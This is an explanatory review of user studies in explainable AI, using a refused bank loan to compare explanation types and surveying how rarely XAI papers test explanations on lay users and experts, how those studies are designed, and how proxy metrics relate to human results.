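# User studies in explainable AI: why they are scarce, and how studies of lay users differ from studies of experts

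## What is a user study of explainable AI, and who are its lay users and expert stakeholders?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. The field has roots in the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s and revived in the 2010s as machine learning spread into decisions about credit, health and policing. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, and a large one can contain millions of interacting variables, so its developers often cannot tell why it produced a particular output. Researchers have invented many methods for explaining such models. In a user study, participants see or use an explanation, and researchers record their understanding, decisions, behaviour or opinions.

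For example, a woman who earns £30,000 a year and has a good credit score asks a bank for a £10,000 loan. The bank's AI system, which predicts whether applicants will repay, rejects her application, and she wants to know why.

### Three explanations of the same refusal

The bank could answer with a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. Suppose the system gives every applicant a score out of 100 and approves those with 50 or more. The average applicant scores 60 and this one scores 40. A feature attribution divides the 20-point gap among the items on her form. Her income lowered her score by 25 points, the size of the loan lowered it by 10, and her credit score raised it by 15. Lenders commonly use two methods of this kind, SHAP and LIME, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026). SHAP divides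 the gap so that the contributions add up to it exactly. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour on cases close to hers and uses that model to score each input. She learns which items lowered her score, but not how much more she would have to earn to be approved.

A counterfactual explanation fills that gap by showing her what would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give almost this case: the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and at £45,000 it would have offered one. They define a counterfactual as a statement of the values of some variables that led to the score, and of other values that would have led to a different score with everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The bank reveals nothing about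 how its model works, which helps if the model is a trade secret. Several counterfactuals can be true at once (she might also have succeeded by asking for £5,000), and Wachter and colleagues argue that a varied set will often help more than the single smallest change.

The bank could also have built its system as a glass-box model, one whose parts people can inspect and interpret intuitively. For example, a small decision tree could approve any applicant with an income of at least £45,000, and approve those with lower incomes only if their credit score is good and the loan is £5,000 or less. The applicant could follow her own case through the tree to the refusal. The bank can add post-hoc methods, such as feature attributions and counterfactuals, to a model it already has, but it must choose a glass-box model at the start, and researchers commonly accept that this choice reduces accuracy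 somewhat. A glass-box model also doesn't guarantee understanding. Even a small tree doesn't explain to the applicant why the threshold is £45,000. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree with thousands of nodes, in which anyone could trace a single path but hardly anyone could comprehend the whole.

### Three levels of evaluation

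All three explanations could be accurate, but reading them doesn't show which works best. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways to test this into three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing real tasks. In lending, that means tracking the outcomes of actual loans. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, varying how much information the company's human evaluators had and whether they saw explanations from the machine. Neither a large volume of information nor explanations alone allowed the evaluators to improve on the machine. With both, they brought the default rate significantly below that of machine-only decisions. The value of the explanations therefore depended on how much other information the evaluators had,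 which a test of the explanations in isolation would not have shown. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu told ASU News about another lending experiment, in which evaluators who saw the algorithm's main reasons did not overrule it much more often but chose better when to do so.

Human-grounded evaluation tests real people on a simplified task. For *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online. Each participant imagined being the applicant in five invented credit applications, three of which the algorithm had decided wrongly, and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. Participants were randomly assigned one of four explanations. Those who saw only an overview of the data available to the algorithm judged 82% of decisions correctly. Those who also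 saw which features mattered and the exact decision rule scored 7 percentage points lower, yet more of them felt confident about challenging a wrong decision. A sample of that size would be very hard to recruit from people whom a bank had just turned down. But no participant had a real loan at stake, and Belton and colleagues warn that the results may be specific to their design.

Some studies fall between these two levels. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that it penalised non-White or female borrowers.

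Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a proxy metric, a score that they take to represent the quality of an explanation. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) uses the size of an explanation as a proxy for how interpretable it is, so a counterfactual with two changes would score better than one with five. For feature attributions, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) includes a measure of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The paper's software replaces the applicant's income with a neutral value, records the model's new probability for its original decision, restores the income, and repeats this for every other feature. If the attribution is right, removing the features it ranks highest should lower that probability most. The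 metric is the negative of the correlation between the importance scores and the resulting probabilities, so a higher number is better.

Proximity, a common proxy for counterfactuals, shows how such a score can part from what an applicant wants. It adds up the changes, each divided by the range of that feature:

proximity(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Suppose incomes in the bank's data span £100,000 and loan sizes span £50,000. Raising an applicant's income by £15,000 then counts as a change of 0.15, and borrowing £5,000 less counts as 0.10. The proximity score therefore favours the smaller loan, which doesn't help an applicant who needs the full £10,000 to mend a roof. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 crowd workers to choose between pairs of counterfactuals for a refused loan. The workers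 preferred the one with the better proximity score in about 64% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is a rough figure for contested cases, because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately picked pairs on which plain proximity disagreed with a weighted version of it. The participants' reasons are more informative than the figure, and one said they would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrow less.

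Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model in question, and possibly also when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. Their general rule is that the claim should match the evaluation. For example, a researcher who says that an explanation helps in lending should test it on lending or something close to it.

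The scheme fits refused loan applicants awkwardly, because they are lay people with a real task of their own. It assigns real tasks to domain experts, such as doctors making diagnoses, and brings in lay people mainly for simplified tasks, as a larger and cheaper pool of participants. In a loan study, members of the public can stand in for either applicants or loan officers, and the two designs produce evidence about different users, even if the same people sign up for both. Belton and colleagues put participants in the applicant's position. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) gave participants the loan officer's job. They approved or rejected eight practice requests and then eight more, with different groups seeing feature attributions, counterfactuals, rules or similar past applicants.

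### The applicant, the loan officer and the developer

The applicant is a lay user, someone with no particular expertise in AI who uses an AI system or is affected by its decisions. A lay user may be highly educated, like a surgeon who applies for a mortgage. According to Wachter and colleagues, an explanation could help the applicant understand why the bank refused, give her grounds to contest the refusal, and show her what to change to succeed next time. European law supports at least the first two purposes. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe its procedure so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet that standard, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might.

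The loan officer is a domain expert, someone trained in the field where the AI is used, who may know little about AI. The officer wants to know whether to follow the system's recommendation. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer similar past applicants and what happened to them. This explanation would be awkward to offer the applicant because it consists of other customers' files. In Lu's account of the lending experiment, good evaluators looked for signs that the algorithm's reasons did not fit the case, and overruled the algorithm when they found them.

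The model's developer is a technical expert, trained in programming, data science or machine learning. Developers want to find faults and improve the model, so they care less about one refusal than about the pattern across thousands. They have also been the main audience for explanations in practice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports interviews with people at organisations that use explainability methods. Engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single predictions, and they used them mostly to check models before release.

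The term "expert stakeholder" covers both the officer and the developer, but they can have different kinds of expertise. The officer knows what a missed payment usually means but may never have heard of SHAP, and the reverse can easily be true of the developer. Banks also have other audiences, including regulators and executives, who want assurance about the system as a whole.

### Explaining something to someone

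These differences follow from what the word "explain" means. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) open *Explainable AI* by quoting Denis Hilton, who wrote in 1990 that the verb is a three-place predicate: "Someone explains something to someone." A sentence about explaining is incomplete without all three parts. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses the terms explainer, explanandum (the thing to explain) and explainee. In the loan example, the explainer is the bank or its software, the explanandum is the refusal, and the explainee could be any of the three people above.

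Miller and colleagues add that why-questions are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually mean "why this rather than that?", but often leave the second part unsaid. The applicant may be asking why the bank refused her rather than approved her. The officer may be asking why the system refused her when it approved a similar customer last week. The developer may be asking why the new version of the model refuses her when the old one did not. A true answer to one of these questions can be no help with the others.

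On Hilton's account, nobody can check whether a system is explainable without knowing who the explanation is for. Participants at a workshop reported in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) made this part of their definition, in which explainability is "for a particular stakeholder in a specific context with a chosen goal". So if the bank's developers test a feature attribution on fellow data scientists and it works, they have shown that the system is explainable to data scientists for the purpose they tested, but they have not yet shown anything about applicants. Even the common remark that a small decision tree is interpretable leaves out the audience. Arya and colleagues include it by calling such a model understandable "by most consumers", which a user study could check.

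The faithfulness of an explanation does not depend on who reads it. An attribution that names the credit score as the reason for a refusal, when the reason was income, misinforms the applicant, the officer and the developer alike. The three-place relation also does not prove that audiences will respond differently, since a short, clear counterfactual might serve all of them. But it does mean that anyone who tests an explanation on one group and makes a claim about another has to show that the findings apply to both.

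McAreavey and colleagues build on this in the introduction to their study of a smart heating system in people's homes. They argue that user studies are so neglected that the neglect has been called XAI's "original sin". One obvious reason is that user studies take time and money. Another difficulty is that AI systems have many kinds of stakeholder with different needs, and lay users are both important and under-represented. Researchers cannot take lay users' numeracy, literacy or technological competence for granted, so the studies that suit them may be very different from those that suit experts. If a study shows participants a bar chart of SHAP scores and asks for a probability on a web form, they need to be able to read the chart, work with percentages and use the form. The bank's developer does all of this every day. If the applicant gives a wrong answer, the researcher may not be able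 to tell whether she had trouble with the explanation or with the questionnaire.

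## How rare are user studies, and how good are the ones that exist?

Researchers have measured the share of XAI papers that include a user study several times since 2017, and their results range from under 1% to about 30%. Much of that range comes from differences in which papers they searched and what they counted as a user study.

### The counts

Miller and colleagues made an early count in 2017 of the 23 papers on a workshop's reading list. They judged 17 to be about XAI, and four of those had an evaluation based on data from human behavioural studies. Another three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate, so four out of 14 may be the fairer figure. Miller and colleagues called their scan illustrative, but still concluded that researchers were not yet running serious behavioural experiments.

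Adadi and Berrada surveyed XAI as a whole in 2018 and found that only 5% of papers evaluated interpretability, according to *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021). Of the 117 papers on counterfactual explanations that Keane and colleagues reviewed, 36 (31%) reported a user study. Many of those studies tested the general idea of a counterfactual rather than a particular algorithm for producing one. The paper's abstract gives the share of methods tested on users as 21% of 100, but a later passage gives it as 25 out of 100. Since 25 is 21% of 117, both figures probably describe the same 25 papers. Only seven of the 100 method papers compared the new method with a rival in a user study.

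The largest count also found the lowest share of XAI papers that test their methods on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian for three months to search Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers and preprints on XAI. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "human feedback" or "user interview" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested their method on people in some form. The other 109 had not. Some claimed that the method was explainable by design and needed no experiment. Others had used human data to train the system, or compared its output with human labels, without testing the explanations on anyone. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected a share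 of 30% or 40%.

Suh and colleagues also summarise a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, who examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences. About one in five evaluated explanations with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few hand-picked examples.

The most recent count is in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. About 11% of the papers claimed to include a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 77% proposed a new method.

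| Review | Year | Papers searched | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 2017 | 17 relevant papers from a workshop reading list | Evaluation using data from human behavioural studies | 24% (4 papers) |
| Adadi and Berrada, as reported by Keane and colleagues | 2018 | Papers from across XAI | Evaluation of interpretability | 5% |
| Keane and colleagues | 2021 | 117 papers on counterfactual explanations | Any user study | 31% (36 papers) |
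| Nauta and colleagues, as reported by Suh and colleagues | 2023 | 300 papers from leading AI conferences | Evaluation with users | About 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 2025 | 18,254 papers and preprints in Scopus | A test of the method on people, found by keyword and confirmed by reading | 0.7% (128 papers) |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 2026 | 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences | A claimed user study, identified by a language model | 11% |

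Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people, most of them academics, who had used post-hoc explanation methods in a recent project. Ten said their intended audience included non-experts, and 17 said it included domain experts from outside machine learning. Only four had used a user study to check whether the explanations were correct. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 12 had used a quantitative metric, and eight had not checked at all. However, the question was about correctness, and a user study is an odd way to check that because participants usually can't see what the model did. Some respondents may have run user studies for other reasons and not mentioned them.

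### Why the counts disagree

How rare user studies appear depends heavily on the denominator. The 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed are 0.7% of everything their first search returned, but 54% of the 237 relevant papers from their second search.

Their first search was broad. It returned any English-language paper, other than reviews, whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". That would include a legal essay on transparent AI, or a paper that uses SHAP to find out which soil measurements predict crop yields, and neither obviously needs a user study. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific papers use explanations to make discoveries that specialists can check directly, but they believe such papers are a small minority. Keane and colleagues looked only at counterfactuals, which researchers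 usually present as advice for someone affected by a decision, so a higher share of papers with user studies is unsurprising. The 617 conference papers fall somewhere between these two sets. About a fifth of them concern mechanistic interpretability, the analysis of a model's internal computations, which is often written for other researchers.

The second search, which determined which papers anyone read, was narrow. To pass, a title or abstract had to contain "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user", followed almost immediately by "test", "trial", "feedback", "interview", or a word beginning with "experiment", "evaluat" or "validat". Because "study" is not on the list, an abstract with the phrase "a user study with 40 participants" would fail unless it also contained an accepted phrase. So would one with "we asked 12 radiologists to rate the heatmaps", which contains neither "human"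 nor "user". Word order also matters, so "evaluation with users" fails even though "user evaluation" passes. Nobody on the team read the 18,001 papers that failed the search, and they all count as having no human evaluation in the 0.7% figure.

Suh and colleagues anticipate some of this, noting that even if their search had missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the true share would be only 7%. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that user studies are uncommon, but it doesn't support the precise figure in their title.

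The conference survey gives one indication of how many papers Suh and colleagues' Scopus search missed. The shares that Moshkovitz and colleagues report for each conference imply about 66 papers with user studies in just two recent editions of each of the three conferences, half as many as Suh and colleagues found in a decade of literature across all fields. The search probably missed some of the 66 because they describe their subject in words it did not cover.

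The 11% figure is uncertain because it comes from a language model's answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of these answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). The check covered all 20 questions, so at most a few of the 25 answers can have been about user studies. If 12% of the model's answers about user studies were wrong, the true share could differ substantially from 11%. However, whether a paper reports a user study is one of the easier questions on the list, and the share stayed between 9% and 11% in all six conference editions.

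Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 XAI papers that feature user studies, nearly five times as many as the 128 that Suh and colleagues found. The 128 are therefore not all the user studies in the field. But the true share can't be calculated from the 607, because those papers were collected for having user studies rather than sampled from XAI papers in general. Dividing 607 by 18,254 gives 3.3%, but that assumes all 607 papers are among the 18,254, and many may not be. The two counts may also use different definitions. Suh and colleagues wanted papers that present an XAI method and test it, which could exclude a psychologist's experiment on explanations that someone else invented.

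The 0.7% is therefore best read as a lower bound. The evidence better supports a share of around one in ten among papers at the main machine-learning conferences, where researchers publish many of the new methods. Both figures are well below the 30% or 40% that Suh's team expected.

### A small share of a growing number

Keane and colleagues observed in 2021 that the proportion of counterfactual papers with user studies was shrinking as the topic expanded. The number of papers with user studies can rise even as their share falls. For example, if a field grows from 100 papers a year to 1,000, and the number with user studies grows from 30 to 110, their share drops from 30% to 11%.

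Successive reviews have covered more and more user studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) identified 97 papers with human evaluations from the previous five years. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) covered 220 from 2012 to 2022, and the collection of 607 followed in 2025. These counts aren't strictly comparable, because each team searched differently and a more thorough search finds more papers in any year. But the increase is large and fits the growth of the field.

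The share indicates how likely it is that someone has tried a given new method on people, and that likelihood is low. The absolute number indicates how much evidence exists about how people respond to explanations in general, and several hundred studies is a substantial amount if the studies are good.

### Security analysts and radiologists

The share of papers with user studies also varies between fields. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 300 papers and selects 75 to represent the main problems. It reports user studies in only 14% of this literature, with a median of eight participants, although 58% of the papers offered explanations to help people such as security analysts make decisions. In 17 papers, Nadeem and colleagues could not tell whom the explanations were for.

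Eight participants can be enough to reveal that a dashboard is confusing, but they are rarely enough to measure an effect. Suppose eight analysts each choose between two explanations. If analysts had no real preference, seven or more of the eight would still choose the same one about 7% of the time. That is above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, so only a unanimous choice would count as significant. If three-quarters of all analysts actually preferred the first explanation, the chance that all eight would choose it would be 0.75⁸, or about 10%. This is the study's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

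User studies appear to be more common in cancer imaging. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies that used XAI on scans such as mammograms and MRI, more than half of them published in 2024. In 193 studies (52%), the researchers validated the explanations in some way. Validation by experts or users was the main approach in 104 studies (28% of the 371). Another 74 (20%) combined several approaches, usually including expert feedback. Between 28% and 48% of the studies therefore consulted people about the explanations.

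These figures are not directly comparable with the 14% in security, because Fotopoulos and colleagues accepted a wider range of evidence. The evaluators were doctors, radiologists and other clinicians, who usually judged whether an explanation matched the way a medical expert would reason. For example, a radiologist might confirm that a heatmap, which colours the parts of a scan that influenced the model most, highlights the tumour. This is a useful check on plausibility, but it doesn't show whether the heatmap helps a radiologist notice when the model is wrong. A heatmap can highlight the right region even when the model misclassifies it. These evaluations also provide no evidence about patients, who are the lay users in this setting.

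The share of papers with user studies also varies within computer science. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from two more specialised conferences in 2025, and found user studies in about 19% of those from CVPR, on computer vision, and 20% of those from ACL, on language processing. These figures are rough because they analysed fewer than 110 papers from each conference. They add that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction venues, which their survey left out. A search limited to machine-learning conferences will therefore miss some of the places where user studies are most likely to appear.

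### What the existing studies leave out

Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 papers, most of which had user studies with serious weaknesses. Most of the studies were not reproducible, did not discuss their limitations, and did not compare against a baseline or a placebo explanation. The participants and settings also had little in common with the real users and application.

Poor reporting contributes to the reproducibility problem. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed, 13 did not state their number of participants and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise, education or relationship to the authors. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, also found studies that omitted participants' age, gender or familiarity with AI, described their procedures unclearly, or did not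 specify their measures. Omitting age may matter little in some experiments, but if a paper omits familiarity with AI, readers cannot tell whether its result applies to data scientists or to members of the public.

Medical studies have similar gaps. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, a survey of studies in which medical practitioners judged explanations, found that reports often omitted the interface, the location and what participants were paid. Few of the studies tested their results for statistical significance, and the survey links this to overly optimistic conclusions.

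Even when a paper describes its participants, they may be the wrong people. Suh and colleagues found many studies that recruited college students to assess explanations meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Some recruited real domain experts, but only two or three. When the team presented its findings at a conference, a researcher in disability studies described an extreme version of this practice, in which developers test tools for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds. The sighted participants can report what it is like to lose their sight for an hour, but not how a blind person uses a tool. Similarly, a computer science student who imagines being refused a loan still reads charts with the benefit of technical training.

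The questions can also favour the method. Suh and colleagues describe many evaluations that amounted to asking participants whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no. The wording suggests the hoped-for answer, and the question measures participants' opinion of the explanation rather than whether they understood it. It would be better to give participants a new loan application and ask them to predict the system's decision. Other papers asked participants to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. A preference for the new explanation in such a comparison is weak evidence that the method is good.

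### Baselines and placebo explanations

What a user study can show depends on the comparison it makes. In the simplest design, one group sees the AI's output alone and another sees the output with an explanation. Keane and colleagues found that most tests of counterfactual methods used this kind of comparison and typically showed some improvement in people's performance or in their judgement of the system. However, this design can't separate the effect of learning why the system produced its output from the effect of having something extra to read that looks like a reason, because the second group received both.

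The extra material could have effects that don't depend on the explanation's content. Participants may slow down and look at the case more carefully. They may trust a system more because it appears to justify its output, or guess that the researchers want them to like the explanation.

A placebo explanation separates the two. It looks like a real explanation but contains no information about the reasons for the output, much as a sugar pill in a drug trial contains no drug. For a refused loan, it might read: "The system refused this application because its assessment of the details provided did not meet the requirements for approval." The sentence has the form of a reason, but it would be true of every refusal.

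Suppose researchers ask three groups of loan officers to find the system's mistakes. Officers who see only the decisions find 50% of the mistakes, those who also see the placebo find 58%, and those who see a feature attribution instead find 60%. Without the placebo group, the researchers would credit the attribution with an improvement of 10 percentage points. Comparing with the placebo group shows that 8 of those points came from seeing any explanation and only 2 from the content of the attribution. The bank could then get most of the benefit by reminding its officers to check each decision again.

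A placebo has to be empty without being false, which is harder to achieve with a chart than with a sentence. If the researchers gave the placebo group a feature attribution with random scores, some officers would believe it and make worse decisions. The real attribution would then seem more helpful than it is, because it was being compared with a misleading one. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, calls explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to the model "bogus explanations". It compared them with no explanation, in a task where participants judged whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. That comparison can test whether a convincing but false explanation changes people's behaviour. To test whether a true explanation helps, researchers would need a group that sees one, and preferably another that sees an empty placebo of about the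 same length and format.

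## Does an explanation have to be tested on people?

The best-known argument for testing explanations on people comes from Miller and colleagues, who borrowed it from software design. Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* had blamed bad software on programmers who designed it for themselves. Miller and colleagues thought that most AI researchers, themselves included, were doing the same with explanations. The people who understood a model best, and least needed it explained, were deciding what counted as a good explanation. Keane and colleagues went further in 2021 and called the neglect of user studies the "original sin" of XAI research. They suspected that researchers were fine-tuning their methods in ways no user would notice.

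Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers who propose a method usually claim that its explanations help some group of people to understand a system or act on its output.
2. Whether an explanation helps depends partly on what those people know, notice and want.
3. Researchers know far more about models than most of those people do, so their own sense of what is clear is a poor guide.
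4. A proxy metric is no better a guide until someone has shown that it predicts how the intended users respond.
5. For most of the metrics in use, nobody has shown this.
6. The claim that an explanation helps people therefore needs evidence from people.

Most of the disagreement is about proxy metrics, which researchers choose because they seem to capture what makes an explanation clear. Two of the most popular metrics for counterfactual explanations look doubtful.

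### Fewer changes and smaller changes

Sparsity is the number of features that a counterfactual changes, and researchers generally assume that fewer is better. An explanation that a house would be worth double with two more rooms and a bigger garden seems easier to take in than one that also lists a larger bathroom, a wider hall and a two-car garage. But few of the papers that Keane and colleagues reviewed named an ideal number, and the numbers given ranged from one or two changes to between eight and 30. Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests, varying the number of changes over a series of studies. Their participants rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one. A metric that gives its best score to a single change would have ranked these explanations in the wrong order. Keane and colleagues expect the best number to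 differ between tables, text and images.

Closeness is the other common choice. Suppose a model puts a two-room house in a low price band, and the owner asks what would move it up. One counterfactual has three rooms and another has 2.312, an example from Keane and colleagues. If houses in the data have between one and nine rooms, the proximity formula given earlier gives 1/8, or 0.125, for the first and 0.312/8, or 0.039, for the second. The second is about three times closer, but no house can have 2.312 rooms. Allowing only whole numbers of rooms would fix this case, but others have no such easy rule. Keane and colleagues show two counterfactuals for an EEG, a recording of electrical activity in the brain. A synthetic one was about ten times closer to the original signal than a real recording was, but it contained a spike unlike the rest of the data. They doubted that users would find either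 plausible.

They also point out that the usual evidence for such metrics is circular. A researcher declares that plausible counterfactuals resemble the training data, builds a method that produces counterfactuals like that, and then cites the resemblance as evidence that they are plausible.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain an AI system's misclassifications of handwritten digits and simple doodles by producing counterfactuals, which showed how the images would have had to differ. Participants made larger, more meaningful edits than necessary, bringing the image closer to a typical member of the other class. By contrast, algorithms that minimise distance from the original image sometimes change the classification by altering pixels too slightly for anyone to see. The explanations that people produce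 may not be the ones that help them most as readers, but the result casts doubt on using closeness to the original as a measure of what people find natural.

### Do proxy metrics predict human results?

Two experiments from 2026 tested this directly, one on counterfactuals and the other on something like feature attributions.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate a total of 85 counterfactuals about whether a mushroom was edible, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. Participants judged whether each explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying, among other things, and the researchers compared the ratings with seven metrics, including sparsity and proximity. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall ratings. It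 measures how much closer a counterfactual is to training cases in its new class than to those in any other class. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of their variation. The other six correlations were all below 0.1.

Those averages combine larger correlations, some positive and some negative. One metric, diversity, is high when a counterfactual changes features that are largely unrelated to one another. It correlated negatively with satisfaction ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. It is uncertain which group liked diversity, because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing it. Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven metrics. On average, the predictions were worse than guessing the mean rating each time.

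The study used at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more and may have missed moderate ones. It also measured participants' opinions, which may not reliably indicate what they understood.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues showed 200 participants a series of wavy lines and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would assign each one to class A or class B. The answer depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, hidden among similar bumps. A coloured highlight, like that of a feature attribution, marked the part that supposedly mattered. Because Baer and colleagues had built the task, they knew the true explanation and could control how faithful the highlight was. It covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch, depending on the group, with the rest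 of the highlight displaced to one side. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap between highlight and true stretch | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Faithfulness clearly mattered, since participants who saw either of the two least faithful versions of the highlights did little better than chance. But raising the overlap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A researcher who improved a method from 55% to 70% could therefore report a substantial gain on a metric without helping anyone. Even among the 51 participants who saw perfect highlights, only 14 could correctly describe the pattern the AI used.

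Baer and colleagues also review earlier comparisons between metrics and human performance, all of which used images. One found no relationship between the metrics and how well people and the AI performed together. Another found no clear link between the metrics and people's ability to predict the AI's output, and for some datasets more faithful explanations were associated with worse predictions. Those studies are harder to interpret because the explanations differed in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness, and participants could often recognise the images without help.

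These results support using metrics to reject very unfaithful explanations, but they give little support to the more common practice of ranking methods by small differences in score.

### Tests on people can mislead too

A study with participants can also measure the wrong thing. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two online experiments about the fat content of meals, using a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the simplified experiment, participants knew how much fat a meal contained and predicted what the AI would decide. In the more realistic one, they saw the AI's recommendation and judged the meal themselves. Both experiments compared explanations that showed photographs of four similar meals with explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

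In the simplified experiment, participants predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either explanation, and 62% preferred the photographs. In the realistic one, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and most also trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and 48% of the time with ingredient lists. Neither the simplified task nor the participants' preferences would have shown which explanation was better for catching mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

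They suspect the reason is mental effort. Participants who have to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, whereas those judging a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. The argument for testing therefore needs a narrower conclusion, that evidence from people counts for the task they performed. Even the realistic experiment was an online quiz with nothing at stake, so its results may not predict how a dietitian would behave.

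The same caution applies to the experiment with wavy lines, where participants also predicted an AI's output. Baer and colleagues reply that being able to predict the output is a minimum requirement. If people can't do so even while concentrating on the explanation, they are unlikely to make better decisions with the AI when they are busy with something else.

### Faithful explanations and persuasive ones

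Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that study participants cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Participants can judge plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is, but a convincing explanation can be false. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and may then make a decision with legal consequences for reasons the model never used.

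User studies can mislead even when they measure performance instead of opinions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a fraudulent explanation system, which highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they tend to follow the classifier when it is right, and their decisions improve. A user study would find that the explanations help, although they reveal nothing about how the classifier reached its output.

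Herman (2017) extends the worry to the whole field in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. The paper distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit users' preferences and expectations. If persuasive methods do better in user studies, journals will publish them and other researchers will copy them. The field could then drift towards telling people what they expect to hear without anyone intending it. There is some evidence that people can be misled in this way. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

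This is a strong argument against treating users' approval as evidence of faithfulness, but a weaker one against user studies, because a perfectly faithful explanation can still give most readers the wrong idea, as it did in the experiment with wavy lines. Researchers can also design a study so that participants never have to judge faithfulness. Baer and colleagues knew the rule that determined the AI's answers, so they could compare participants' beliefs with it. Herman suggests that researchers first build the most faithful explanation they can and check it with metrics, then adapt it for users and test the adaptation separately. For example, they might fit a decision tree with 40 levels and then cut it down to ten.

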